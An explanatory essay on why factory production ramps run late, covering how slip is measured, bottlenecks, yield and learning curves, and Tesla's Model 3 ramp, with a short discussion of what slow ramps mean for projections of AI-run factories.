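# Late and failed factory ramps, from the Tesla Model 3 to the Boeing 787, and what they imply for AI-run factories

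## What a production ramp is and how its lateness is measured

A production ramp, or ramp-up, is the period in which a new factory or product line goes from its first saleable unit to its planned steady output. Products as different as cars, aircraft, satellites and memory chips go through one. A line may make a handful of units in its first week and, with the same machines, thousands a week a year or two later. Meanwhile, customers wait for goods and investors wait for a return, since a plant earns little until it nears full output. Ramps also matter to forecasters who expect artificial intelligence to run factories that build further factories, because each plant's output would equip the next.

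*The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes the ramp as scaling up a process from a small, laboratory-like setting to high volume. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) places it between the end of development and the full use of capacity. It calls the development period time-to-market and the time needed to reach full capacity time-to-volume. During the ramp, a firm understands its new process poorly, so output and yield (the share of units that pass without scrap or rework) are both low.

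Writers disagree about when a ramp starts. In *Coordination and Cooperation during Production Ramp-up*, a survey of 71 European manufacturers, Gross and Renner (2010) start it at the first production run on near-final machinery, when the units are still trials. Starting at the first saleable unit gives a shorter ramp and is practical because outsiders can usually see a first sale. Under that convention, ramp time runs from the first saleable unit until the factory reaches its full designed rate, and construction lag is the time from the commitment of resources to the first saleable unit.

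### From design release to steady rate

A new line begins with design release, when engineers freeze the drawings firmly enough for other people to place orders based on them. Toolmakers then cut the moulds, dies and fixtures that shape or hold that particular product. Meanwhile, builders put up a new hall or clear an old one. Tesla took 46 days to clear its former Model S and Model X line in Fremont, California, for its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Fitters then install the equipment, and technicians commission it by running the machines until they work together.

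The firm makes trial units only after that. *From product development to market introduction*, a study of the research literature on ramps, distinguishes a pre-series from the pilot production that follows. The firm then releases the product, delivers the first unit to a customer, and begins to increase output. The ramp ends when output reaches a steady rate, which the study calls normal productivity.

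In real projects these stages overlap, and companies label them as they like. In October 2025, Tesla listed the Cybercab, its purpose-built driverless taxi, as under construction. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed the car as in "pilot production" and gave no capacity. In July, its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed the car as in production, with a capacity of more than 125,000 a year. By contrast, Tesla's Cybertruck pickup already had a listed capacity of more than 125,000 a year when it moved from "tooling" to "pilot production" in October 2023, weeks before the first customer deliveries (InsideEVs, 2023).

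Tesla's car plant in Texas illustrates the time scales. Tesla announced the plant in July 2020 and began production there in December 2021, a construction lag of about 17 months if the announcement marks the commitment. It reported making 1,000 cars a week in June 2022 and 3,000 a week that December. Tesla's 2026 tables list more than 250,000 Model Ys a year for the site, or about 4,800 a week, so after a year of production the plant had reached about three fifths of the rate listed today.

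### Capacity, rates and units

"Nameplate" comes from electrical engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Generator nameplate capacity* explains that a generator's maximum output, as rated by its manufacturer, appears on a plate fixed to the machine. *Definition: Nameplate Capacity*, on the energy-data wiki OpenEI, extends the term to chemical plants, refineries and mines, where it means the intended full-load sustained output. A factory's nameplate capacity is likewise the output it is designed or stated to reach when everything works, so the figure exists before the factory is built.

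Installed capacity is a narrower measure, the output that the machines already in place could make. Tesla warns under its capacity tables that "installed capacity ≠ current production rate" and that limitations may emerge as production approaches capacity. For lines in "early ramp", the listed figure also includes capacity that the company only expects. Actual output can be far lower. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla built 8,822 vehicles of all models other than the 3 and the Y. Even if all of them had been Cybertrucks, the annual rate would have been about 28% of the Cybertruck's listed capacity. This gap alone does not prove a slow ramp, since a company may build less than it can because orders are weak.

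Output is measured as a rate, and the measurement period matters a great deal. A burst rate scales up the best day or week to a longer period, while a sustained rate is the average over a quarter or more. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants the company to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) converts this to 1.04 million a year if the plant holds that pace for 52 weeks.

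Measured lateness also depends on which units are counted. A unit is built when it leaves the end of the line, accepted when an inspector or the customer passes it, and deployed when it does the work it was bought for. Carmakers usually publish deliveries, which roughly correspond to acceptance. Deliveries can run behind production or ahead of it. Tesla built 408,386 vehicles and delivered 358,023 in the first quarter of 2026, then built 451,758 and delivered 480,126 in the second, as it sold down its stock. Deployment can trail production by much more. Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026) found 349 Cybercabs among the robotaxis on the Texas public register on 18 October, which is about one day's output at the listed capacity. The register would miss Cybercabs that Tesla had built but not yet declared as robotaxis, so Tesla had probably built more.

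### Who states a capacity, and to whom

Investors, customers and regulators each see a different one of these numbers. Tesla addresses its capacity tables to investors and files them with the US securities regulator, while customers mostly hear delivery dates. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk now gives late 2027 as the delivery date for Optimus and blames the robot's hands, durability and AI.

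Power plants follow stricter rules for reporting capacity. The US Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* distinguishes nameplate capacity, which the manufacturer sets, from net capacity, which a performance test typically determines. Operators report nameplate capacity to the government on an EIA form, which defines it as the sum of the ratings on all the nameplates at a site. Tesla describes no comparable test for its installed capacities. They are the company's own estimates, and the warning beneath them suggests that Tesla has not yet run every line at its listed capacity.

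Tesla's Optimus robot line shows how much statements about a ramp can differ at one time. Tesla designed the first line for a million robots a year, and Musk told investors in October 2026 that most of the equipment for this was already in Fremont, Teslarati reports. Yet Tesla's capacity table from the same week called the line "early ramp" and left its capacity blank, as Yi (2026) noted in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Tesla published no output figure.

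### An invented factory

This example uses invented numbers to show the differences, because no company publishes all the real ones. Suppose a firm builds a plant to make warehouse robots, with a nameplate capacity of 1,000 a week, or 52,000 a year. It promises that output will rise in a straight line from the first saleable robot to 1,000 a week at the end of week 52. Output would average 500 a week over that year, so the firm is promising 26,000 robots by week 52.

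The first robot comes out on the promised day. Fitters finish installing the machines in week 26. In week 52 the managers add weekend shifts, finish a backlog of robots that had been half-assembled for weeks, and ship exactly 1,000. Output falls back the following week. The table gives the average number of robots per week in each quarter.

| Quarter | Planned | Built | Accepted | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
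| 1 | 125 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 375 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 625 | 180 | 150 | 120 |
| 4 | 875 | 320 | 280 | 240 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 480 | 430 | 370 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 680 | 620 | 550 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 860 | 800 | 730 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 | 880 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 960 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

People can honestly give different dates for when the plant reached capacity, depending on what they measure. An investor who looks at installed capacity will say month 6, when it reaches 52,000 a year, half a year ahead of the promise. A journalist who goes by the record week will say the firm hit its target on the promised day. The production manager, who trusts only a full quarter's average, will say the start of quarter 8, at the end of month 21. Inspectors do not pass 1,000 a week until quarter 9, and customers do not put 1,000 a week to use until quarter 10.

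### Three measures of lateness

Slip is the time between the date by which a firm promised to reach a production rate and the date it reached that rate. The promised date was the end of month 12, so the slip in sustained production is 21 − 12 = 9 months. Dividing the slip by the planned ramp time gives a multiple that can be compared across products, here 9 / 12 = 0.75. The third measure is the total output by the promised date as a share of the output promised by then. Over the first four quarters the plant built 13 × (20 + 80 + 180 + 320) = 7,800 robots, which is 30% of the 26,000 promised.

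| What counts as reaching 1,000 a week | Month reached | Slip | Slip ÷ planned ramp time | Share of promised output by week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines installed | 6 | 6 months early | −0.5 | not applicable |
| Best week (burst rate) | 12 | none | 0 | not applicable |
| Quarterly average built | 21 | 9 months | 0.75 | 30% |
| Quarterly average accepted | 24 | 12 months | 1.0 | 25% |
| Quarterly average deployed | 27 | 15 months | 1.25 | 20% |

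Customers need to know the slip in months, but that figure doesn't show how large the slip is relative to the planned length. Nine months is a modest overrun on a five-year aircraft programme and a serious one on a one-year ramp. The multiple corrects for this, but it depends on where the ramp begins. If the firm had made trial robots for three months before the first sale and counted those months as part of the ramp, as Gross and Renner's definition does, the planned ramp would be 15 months long and the same slip would give a multiple of 0.6.

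Cumulative share can be calculated without deciding when the plant "reached" a target, and a stunt barely changes it. The record week added 1,000 robots, under 4% of the promised total. But the measure depends on the shape of the promised ramp. Musk described the Optimus ramp to investors as an S curve with a shallow start, and a firm that promises such a curve promises fewer early units. If the invented firm had done so and promised 20,000 robots by week 52 instead of 26,000, the same 7,800 robots would be a 39% share instead of 30%.

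All three measures need a fixed promised date. Companies revise their dates, and a firm that moves its target to month 21 during the ramp can then report that it arrived on time. It is sounder to measure from the first date stated in public, although this doesn't separate slow work from an optimistic promise, and first dates may well be optimistic. None of the three measures includes cost. Gross and Renner count a ramp as a success when it meets its time and quality targets, even if it goes over budget, so a firm that meets the promised date by paying for overtime and spare machines is not late.

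By the end of quarter 7, the plant had built 34,060 robots, compared with 65,000 in the plan. It runs at the planned rate from then on, so the gap of 30,940 stays constant. That gap equals about 31 weeks of full output, less than the 39 weeks of slip because the line was making some robots throughout the delay. The 31-week figure is more useful for calculating total output over many years.

Suppose the robots build and staff a second plant of the same size, and the job takes 26,000 of them. The first plant was planned to have made that many by the end of week 52. It actually builds the 26,000th during week 82, and customers don't have 26,000 at work until week 91. Projections in which AI-run factories multiply depend on the doubling time, which is how long the stock of factories or robots takes to double. In this example, the slow ramp lengthens one part of that time from 52 weeks to 82 or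 91. How much should a slow ramp reduce projected growth, and does every new generation of factories face the same delay again?

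## Why output climbs slowly on a new line

Whether a second factory repeats the first one's delay depends on what caused it. Part of the cause is mechanical, and simple multiplication explains much of that part. The rest is that engineers don't yet know what is wrong with a process nobody has run at volume, and they usually have to find out on the same machines that should be making products to sell.

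### The slowest step and the stopped station

On a serial line every unit passes through every station in turn, so the line cannot deliver more than its slowest station can handle. That station is the bottleneck. If the stations can process c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ units a week, then

weekly output ≤ min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose that testing in the invented robot factory can already handle the nameplate capacity of 1,000 robots a week, and that engineers raise the other steps to 1,000 one by one, always working on the current bottleneck.

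| Step | Weekly capacity at the start | Factory output after engineers raise this step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints | 250 | 700 | 450 |
| Wiring | 700 | 760 | 60 |
| Battery packs | 760 | 850 | 90 |
| Final assembly | 850 | 1,000 | 150 |

If each repair takes six weeks, output jumps from 250 to 700 in the first six weeks and then needs another 18 to gain the remaining 300. After the second repair, an outsider could easily conclude that the ramp had stalled, although the engineers were working as hard as before. They could save the 18 weeks by repairing all four steps at once, but they don't yet know about all four. The wiring station has never received more than 250 sets of joints a week, so nobody has seen it reach its limit of 700.

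Breakdowns add to this. Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a station is able to work. If the stations stand directly behind one another with no stock between them, one stopped station stops the whole line. For n stations that fail independently and have the same availability a,

line availability = aⁿ

If a line stops whenever any of its 40 stations stops, and each station works 98% of the time, the line runs for 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% of the time. Each station is then down for 29 minutes in a full day. Cutting that to about 7 minutes raises each station to 99.5% and the line to 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 82%, which nearly doubles the factory's output.

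The formula somewhat underestimates how much the line runs, because it assumes stations can break down while the line is stopped, and many machines fail only when they are working. If stations fail only while running, each hour of running leads to an average of 0.02 / 0.98 hours of repair per station, or 0.82 hours for all 40. The line then runs for one hour in every 1.82, or 55% of the time. At 99.5%, the same correction gives 83%, which is close to the formula's result.

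A buffer is a stock of half-finished units between two stations that lets one part of the line keep running while another is stopped. With a buffer in the middle, each half of the 40-station line runs 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time, and if the buffer is large enough, the whole line approaches 67% instead of 45%. Three buffers, which divide the line into four blocks of ten stations, raise the ceiling to 82%. Real buffers help less because they are limited in size. On a line that makes one unit a minute, a 30-unit buffer covers a stop of at most half an hour. It covers the next stop only if the upstream stations have had time to refill it, which requires them to run faster than the rest for a while.

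Buffers also delay the discovery of faults. If an upstream station starts drilling holes in the wrong place, the first bad unit waits behind the 30 good ones already in the buffer, and the station makes about 30 more bad units before anyone notices. During a ramp, a firm therefore has good reasons to want both long and short buffers.

### Yield and rework

New processes can have very low yields. In chipmaking, yields sometimes start well below 50%, and one percentage point is worth millions of dollars a month, according to Bohn and Lapré's *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*. One reason is that companies develop processes under easier conditions than those in the factory. Terwiesch and Xu describe how a drug company writes its process recipe with highly trained staff, small batches and very precise equipment, then hands it to an ordinary workforce whose machines often cannot hold the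 same tolerances. Chemists also cannot scale a reaction from 10 grams to 10 kilograms by multiplying every specification by a thousand.

Pass rates multiply along a line just as availabilities do. If each of 40 stations does its job correctly 99% of the time, 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% of robots come off the line without a fault. Of 1,000 robots started in a week, 670 pass and 330 fail. What the faulty 330 do to output depends on where the repairs happen:

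- If they go back through the same line, each good robot needs on average 1 / 0.67 ≈ 1.5 trips. The line still makes 1,000 trips a week, so it delivers 670 good robots, and every repaired robot has taken the place of a new one.
- If the firm scraps them, it also delivers 670, and it loses the materials as well.
- If a separate repair bench can fix 200 a week, the firm delivers 870, and 130 more robots join the queue every week. After ten weeks, 1,300 unfinished robots stand in the yard.

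The repair bench looks best on paper, but it is also the option most likely to mislead, because a firm that reports how many robots it has built will include those in the yard.

The location of a fault on the line also matters. A part that fails before the bottleneck wastes only the part, because the bottleneck still has other work. A unit that fails after the bottleneck has also used bottleneck time that the factory cannot get back. Bohn and Terwiesch, in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, therefore argue that yield matters most when capacity is short, as it is during a ramp, and that a firm that looks only at cost per unit will underestimate its value. In their examples from hard disk manufacturing, three more percentage points of yield can be worth about 6% of revenue and 17% of contribution (revenue minus variable costs). At a starting yield of 50%, for instance, three more points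 mean 6% more good units to sell from the same machines. They also calculate that an eight-point gain can outweigh an increase of 20 dollars an hour in direct wages. A machine that replaces workers but lowers yield by several points can therefore lose money.

The separate losses combine into one formula:

good output = nameplate capacity × availability × speed × yield

A line that runs 82% of the time, at 90% of its designed speed and with a 67% yield, produces about 49% of its nameplate capacity. Reaching 90% of nameplate requires an average of about 96.5% across the three measures, so late in a ramp none of them can be much lower than that.

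### Learning curves

The engineer T. P. Wright published a regularity in aircraft production in 1936 that still underlies most forecasts of manufacturing cost. Each time cumulative output doubles, the labour needed for one more unit falls by a constant percentage. If h(n) is the number of hours that the nth unit takes,

h(n) = h(1) × n⁻ᵇ

On an "80% curve", the hours per unit fall to 80% of their previous level each time cumulative output doubles, so b = −log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.322. If the first robot takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The 100th takes 227 and the 1,000th takes 108. Each doubling requires twice as many units as the last, so hours fall quickly at first and then slowly.

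This gives a ramp with a particular shape if labour is the only thing that limits output. Suppose the robot factory employs 1,000 people for 40 hours a week. In any week it can make 40,000 / h(n) robots, which equals 40 × n^0.322. Adding this up over time gives a weekly output after t weeks of roughly

192 × t^0.475

The factory reaches 500 robots a week in its eighth week and 1,000 a week in its 33rd, after building about 22,000. The second half of the climb takes more than three times as long as the first, although nothing has gone wrong. If the factory had promised a steady, straight-line rise to nameplate capacity, the promise would look cautious for two months, and then output would fall short of it.

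Field data give some support to the 80% figure. Irwin and Klenow (1994) followed seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, using quarterly data on individual firms from 1974 to 1992, and found learning rates of 20% on average. But the speed of learning can vary widely, even within one company. Bohn and Lapré found that the cumulative production one chip company needed to raise yield by ten points ranged from fewer than 10 to more than 200 units (the units are disguised to protect the company). The company did better where it had better systems for observing the process, knowledge that carried over from other products, and more resources for experiments.

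Wright's law does not establish that production itself causes learning. Output, time and engineering work all accumulate together during a ramp, so a fitted curve alone cannot separate their effects. If production drives the learning, a firm can learn faster by building more, but if engineering drives it, building more mostly produces more defective units. Economists call the first view "learning by doing", but the chip evidence leans towards the second. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yield and cost, and rejects the idea that it is a by-product of volume.

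Bekaert, a Belgian maker of steel wire, ran one of its production lines as a laboratory for learning. Bohn and Lapré report that the number of improvement projects completed on that line explained its productivity curve. Three other lines tried to copy the method, struggled with it, and went back to relying on ordinary experience. So deliberate learning can drive the whole curve, but a company can't get it simply by ordering its own staff to do it.

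Terwiesch and Xu also use Zangwill and Kantor's earlier rule that each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort. Under this rule, a process that starts at 50% yield rises to 75%, then 87.5%, then about 94%. The first round of effort raises good output by half, the second by 17% and the third by 7%. The rule doesn't depend on hours of labour, but it produces the same slow approach to nameplate capacity.

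### Experiments and production on the same machines

If engineering drives learning, engineers need time on the same machines that production needs. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, a 2001 paper by Terwiesch and Bohn, models this conflict. In the model, learning comes from deliberate experiments, which use up capacity now and raise yield later. Line speed also matters, because a faster line makes more defects. Terwiesch and Bohn treat the problem as a dynamic program, a method that finds the best series of decisions over time by accounting for how each decision affects later ones.

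Selling prices are high during a ramp, so each unit lost to an experiment is expensive. But early learning is worth more than late learning, because more units benefit from it.

In an invented example, a line can start 13,000 units a quarter and has a yield of 50%. Using 20% of its capacity for experiments for one quarter would raise yield to 70% from the next quarter on.

| When the firm experiments | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Good units in the year |
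|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 26,000 |
| Q1 | 5,200 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 32,500 |
| Q2 | 6,500 | 5,200 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 29,900 |
| Q4 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 5,200 | 24,700 |

If prices stay constant, the firm should experiment at once, even though its first-quarter output falls by a fifth. Waiting until the second quarter gains 1,300 units at first-quarter prices but loses 3,900 at later prices, so it is worthwhile only if the first-quarter price is more than three times the later one. Managers who believe that learning comes from production itself would choose the first row and end the year 20% behind. The paper examines what happens when managers misunderstand where learning comes from. Running the line faster can also reduce output, since a 10% increase in speed that lowers yield from 50% to 45% produces slightly fewer good units and uses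 10% more material.

Experiments conflict with production only when they take capacity from units the firm could sell. A plant with few orders can experiment on idle machines, and a firm with a separate pilot line can run many of its trials there. Some experiments take almost no capacity. Engineers can measure how ordinary production varies and look for causes in the data, although Bohn and Lapré point out that such data cannot predict the effect of a radical change, such as a new type of machine. Engineers can also make deliberate changes small enough that the output is still good. As far as Bohn and Lapré know, factories have hardly used this method, while Amazon and Google use it constantly to tune their web pages.

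Experiments also take time. In a chip plant, experimental lots (batches of silicon wafers) move through production alongside normal ones. Engineers can mark a lot as "hot", which puts it at the front of every queue and roughly halves its travel time but slows the normal lots. Even then, Bohn and Lapré write, one cycle of planning, running and analysing an experiment generally takes more than a month. A plant can run dozens of experiments side by side, but when each one depends on the result of the last, it can usually complete fewer than twelve a year.

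Many results are also hard to read. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, took detailed yield data from five chip plants and simulated the same experiments in each, to see how often random variation in the process would lead engineers to the wrong conclusion. The plants differed by a factor of four to ten. Elementary statistics shows why such a gap matters. Suppose a change really does raise yield by three points, and yield normally varies from lot to lot with a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about

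2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 3)² ≈ 174 lots

with the change and as many without it. In a plant where the standard deviation is 2.5 points, 11 of each are enough. A project that may use seven lots a week, the quota Bohn and Lapré give as an example, would need 50 weeks in the first plant and about three in the second. Good engineers do better than this crude comparison, for instance by splitting each lot into a treated and an untreated half. Still, a plant that cannot hold its process steady learns slowly, and a plant in early ramp is rarely steady.

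### Freezing the process

A firm can also make its own learning obsolete. Terwiesch and Xu separate the quality of the process recipe from the factory's knowledge of how to carry it out, much as a pianist's skill at one piece differs from the difficulty of the piece. In their model, knowledge follows a simple rule:

knowledge = starting knowledge + α × learning effort − β × changes to the recipe

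Here α measures how quickly the firm learns, and β measures how disruptive each change is. Yield rises with knowledge, but more slowly as it approaches 100%. Changes to the recipe lower the cost of each unit in the long run. Terwiesch and Xu show that the best policy can be to postpone all changes during the ramp, even when they cost nothing to make. This holds when the firm starts with little knowledge, when learning is difficult, and when the product has a short life and steeply growing demand.

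Their model formalises "copy exactly", a policy that Intel introduced around 1991. Intel equips each production plant with the same machines as the plant that developed the process, and allows no modifications until yield is high at high volume. In Intel's data, yield fell after the move to volume production with the 1.0-micrometre process, the last that Intel ramped without the policy. With the 0.5-micrometre process, which Intel ramped under the policy, yield continued along the development plant's curve.

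The evidence deserves some caution because the comparison covers two processes from different years and Intel's foundation helped fund the research. Most competitors knew about the policy and chose not to adopt it. The policy also left Intel with old machinery, and Intel later had trouble raising the yield of its 0.18-micrometre Pentium, which helped its rival AMD gain market share. The model also leaves out the day-to-day uncertainty that engineers face. A weaker conclusion, that changes during a ramp cost more than they appear to, seems safe. Kim, Glock and Emde (2021), in *Production planning for a ramp-up process in a multi-stage production system*, likewise note that early adjustments to a process are costly and may delay the product's introduction.

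### Experience that fades or stays behind

Wright's law assumes that a firm keeps everything it learns. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, tested this with production data from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Earlier studies had mostly used military aircraft, whose production is less exposed to the uncertainties of a commercial market. On the simple learning hypothesis, the cost of an aircraft should have kept falling as cumulative output rose. It did not, and Benkard found strong support for a model in which experience depreciates. In such a model the firm's useful experience E changes each year according to

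E(next year) = δ × E(this year) + aircraft built

where δ is the share that survives. As an invented case, let a firm build 40 aircraft a year and keep 75% of its experience. Its experience levels off at 40 / (1 − 0.75) = 160 aircraft, however many it has built in total. If orders then fall to 20 a year, experience drifts down towards 80, and on an 80% curve the hours per aircraft rise by 25%. Cumulative output grows throughout. A ramp that stops and starts therefore loses ground during every pause.

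It also matters where the knowledge gained from experience is kept. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from one assembly plant of a major carmaker to follow learning in hundreds of separate processes on the line. Workers were an important channel for learning, but they did not retain most of the knowledge. Levitt and his colleagues find this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity, which would preserve a lesson even after the worker who noticed it leaves. The evidence comes from only one plant of an established carmaker, and a young company may well have no such systems. But if the finding holds more widely, copying a plant's procedures and tools would transfer more of that knowledge than moving its staff would.

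Even a partial transfer of experience helps a lot. In the robot factory above, the first plant had to build about 22,000 robots to reach 1,000 a week. On the 80% curve, a second plant with the same workforce and some share of that experience would start at 1,000 × share^0.322 robots a week.

| Share of the first plant's experience that carries over | Weekly output at the start |
|---|---|
| All | 1,000 |
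| 50% | 800 |
| 10% | 480 |
| 1% | 230 |
| None | 40 |

These figures assume that labour hours are the only limit, but late machines and missing parts would also hold the second plant back. How much experience transfers also depends on how similar the plants and products are. Only some of Lockheed's experience carried over from one generation of the TriStar to the next. Less experience transfers between companies. Irwin and Klenow found that a chipmaker learns three times as much from a unit it makes itself as from a unit another firm makes.

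*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces part of the loss in chip plants to knowledge specific to the place where engineers developed the process. Companies did better with new processes when they had dedicated development facilities, put development close to manufacturing, and duplicated the equipment between the two, which fits Intel's policy. The study also found that new processes disrupted learning on existing ones, because debugging the new ones took scarce engineers away. A company that starts its second plant while output at the first is still climbing may slow both.

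## Tesla's Model 3 and automation that did not work at first

Tesla published weekly output targets for the Model 3, its mid-sized electric sedan, and later reported its actual output, so the two can be compared. In February 2017, Tesla (2017) told shareholders that production would start in July, exceed 5,000 cars a week at some point in the fourth quarter, and reach 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. Production started in July as planned. In the table, the weekly average is the quarter's total divided by 13. The last column covers the final seven days of each quarter, except at the end of 2017, when it covers the final seven working days.

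| Quarter | What Tesla had promised | Cars built | Weekly average | Last seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2017 | Just over 1,500 cars | 260 | 20 | – |
| Q4 2017 | 5,000 a week by the end of the year | 2,425 | 187 | 793 |
| Q1 2018 | 5,000 a week late in the quarter, cut in January to 2,500 | 9,766 | 751 | 2,020 |
| Q2 2018 | 5,000 a week by the end of June | 28,578 | 2,198 | 5,031 |
| Q3 2018 | 6,000 a week by late August, and 50,000 to 55,000 cars in all | 53,239 | 4,095 | 5,300 |

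In August 2017, Tesla said it was "confident" of building 1,500 Model 3s, and of reaching 5,000 a week by the end of the year (Tesla, 2017). Two months later, *Tesla Model 3 Production Is 84% Lower Than What Elon Musk Promised* (Korosec, 2017) reported that Tesla had built 260 and delivered 220, against Musk's prediction of more than 1,600. (Tesla later put deliveries at 222.) In November, Tesla moved the 5,000 target to late in the first quarter of 2018 (Tesla, 2017), and in January to the end of the second (Fortune, 2018). It met that last deadline, building 5,031 cars in a week (Tesla, 2018).

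### From one good week to a steady rate

Tesla built a third of its cars for the fourth quarter of 2017 in the last seven working days. The last week's share of quarterly production was 21% in the first quarter of 2018, based on figures Electrek (2018) reported, then 18% in the second quarter and 10% in the third. On a perfectly steady line it would be about 8%. Until the summer of 2018, then, the record weeks were a poor guide to production over the whole quarter.

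Tesla first built 5,000 Model 3s in a week six months late, and its quarterly average almost certainly did not pass that rate until the second quarter of 2019. Tesla (2018) put the average for the third quarter of 2018 at roughly 4,300 a week, excluding planned shutdowns. For the fourth quarter, Tesla (2019) gave only the total for all models, about 86,600. An average of 5,000 Model 3s a week would have left 21,600 for the Model S and Model X, but Tesla delivered 27,607 of those and had started the quarter with few in stock, so Model 3 production almost certainly averaged less than 5,000. Tesla (2019) reported 62,950 Model 3s for the first quarter of 2019, just under 5,000 a week, and InsideEVs (2019) reported 72,531 for the second, about 5,600 a week.

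Tesla reached the sustained rate 15 months after the end of 2017, if that is dated to the start of that quarter. It had planned a six-month ramp, from July to December 2017, so the delay was as long as the planned ramp when measured by the best week and 2.5 times as long when measured by the quarterly average. Tesla could fairly object to the second figure, because it had promised to exceed 5,000 a week "at some point", which a single week would satisfy.

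Tesla lost less output than either delay suggests. At 5,000 cars a week from the start of 2018, it would have built 130,000 by the end of June, but it built 38,344. By the end of March 2019, the gap had grown to about 111,000 cars, using an estimate of 59,000 for production in the fourth quarter of 2018. That is 22 weeks of output at the promised rate, or about five months. This total excludes the shortfall in 2017, which depends on how quickly Tesla had planned to raise production in those months.

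Tesla's target of 10,000 cars a week slipped further. In November 2017, three months after repeating it for 2018, Tesla said that it had always meant to add the capacity only once it had reached 5,000 a week. In August 2018, Tesla (2018) expected to hit 10,000 "sometime next year". By early 2019, Tesla (2019) was aiming for 7,000 a week in Fremont, with the other 3,000 to come from a new factory in Shanghai. Tesla (2019) reported 79,837 Model 3s for the third quarter of 2019, or about 6,100 a week, the first reported quarter to average the 6,000 that Tesla had once expected by August 2018. A year later, nearly two years after the original target date, Tesla (2020) reported 128,044 Model 3s and Model Ys together, or about 9,850 a week, even with a second car factory.

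### The module line in Nevada

The first bottleneck was at Gigafactory 1, Tesla's battery plant in Nevada. Machines there pack battery cells into modules, and four modules go into an aluminium case to make one car's battery pack. To supply 5,000 cars a week, the plant must make 20,000 modules, or one every 30 seconds around the clock.

According to Tesla's letter of November 2017, the drive-unit, seat, paint and stamping lines had already run, in short bursts, fast enough for more than 1,000 cars a week. Body welding, battery-pack assembly and final assembly had reached about 500. Tesla still built an average of 187 cars a week that quarter, because the module line lagged far behind the others and no car could be finished without modules.

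The battery module line had four zones, and outside suppliers of manufacturing systems had handled key elements of the first two. Tesla took over both zones, substantially redesigned them, and moved its best engineers to programming the robots. It blamed both the automated process and the complexity of the module, which it had designed itself, so the suppliers' work was at most part of the problem. This happened even though Tesla had brought expertise in-house in January 2017 by buying Grohmann Engineering, a German specialist in automated manufacturing, partly to develop processes for the Model 3.

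In February 2018, the module line was still limiting Model 3 production. EVANNEX, a Tesla accessories seller, reported in its blog coverage of Tesla's investor call that workers were doing some of the module work by hand and that Tesla expected new automated lines in March. Musk denied that the cars were hand-made, saying "it's not artisanal."

Tesla relieved the bottleneck with a less ambitious approach. As a stopgap, it added several semi-automated lines, on which people and machines share the work, and it improved the original lines. In May, Tesla (2018) reported that it had largely overcome the problem and expected to make modules for 5,000 cars a week even before it installed the fully automated line that its German engineers had built. Tesla did not report how much of the gain came from the semi-automated lines and how much from improving the original ones.

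Tesla also stopped the factory to make it faster. According to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Built 34,494 Cars In The 1st Quarter* (2018), several short shutdowns to upgrade equipment helped double the weekly rate in early 2018. Tesla planned about ten more days of downtime for the second quarter, equal to about 3,200 cars at April's best rate of 2,270 a week. In the last week of June, Tesla built 2,761 more cars than in that April week, so if the shutdowns produced most of the gain, it recovered the loss in little more than a week at the new rate. This is the trade between experiments and output from the previous section, and here Tesla gave up very little output to learn early.

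### Robots and a tent in Fremont

Once modules were flowing, the next constraint appeared in Fremont. General assembly is the stage that adds seats, wheels, wiring, glass and other parts to a painted body, and Tesla called its main Model 3 assembly line GA3. In November 2017, final assembly had reached about 500 cars a week in bursts. Nobody could test it at several thousand a week without the battery packs to put in the cars, just as the wiring station's limit in the invented robot factory stayed hidden until the joints arrived. Tesla recognised GA3 as a likely constraint only in the second quarter of 2018.

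Tesla had designed GA3 to be short, dense and automatic. It ran on several levels and had fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than a conventional assembly line by Tesla's count. Hundreds of robotic lifters carried components to it. Tesla blamed the trouble on the line's density and on the lifters, which were often out of service.

Packing hundreds of machines into a tight space tends to reduce the time a line can run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line depends on 200 lifters, that each works 99.5% of the time, and that any stopped lifter stops the line. The line then runs 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, or about 50% if lifters fail only while they are running. In a real factory, not every lifter would be that critical. But a dense line has little floor space for buffers, so each stop affects more of the line, and technicians have less room to reach a broken machine or carry parts around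 it. Compactness saves money when everything works, but it probably made GA3 harder to fix.

Tesla responded by cutting back automation in part of the material-flow system, which carries parts to the line, and in two steps of general assembly. The Truth About Cars' *One Hell of a Ramp* (2018) describes another line, GA4, that Tesla built in a tent outside the Fremont plant. GA4 copied the layout and processes of the older Model S and Model X line, which was much less automated.

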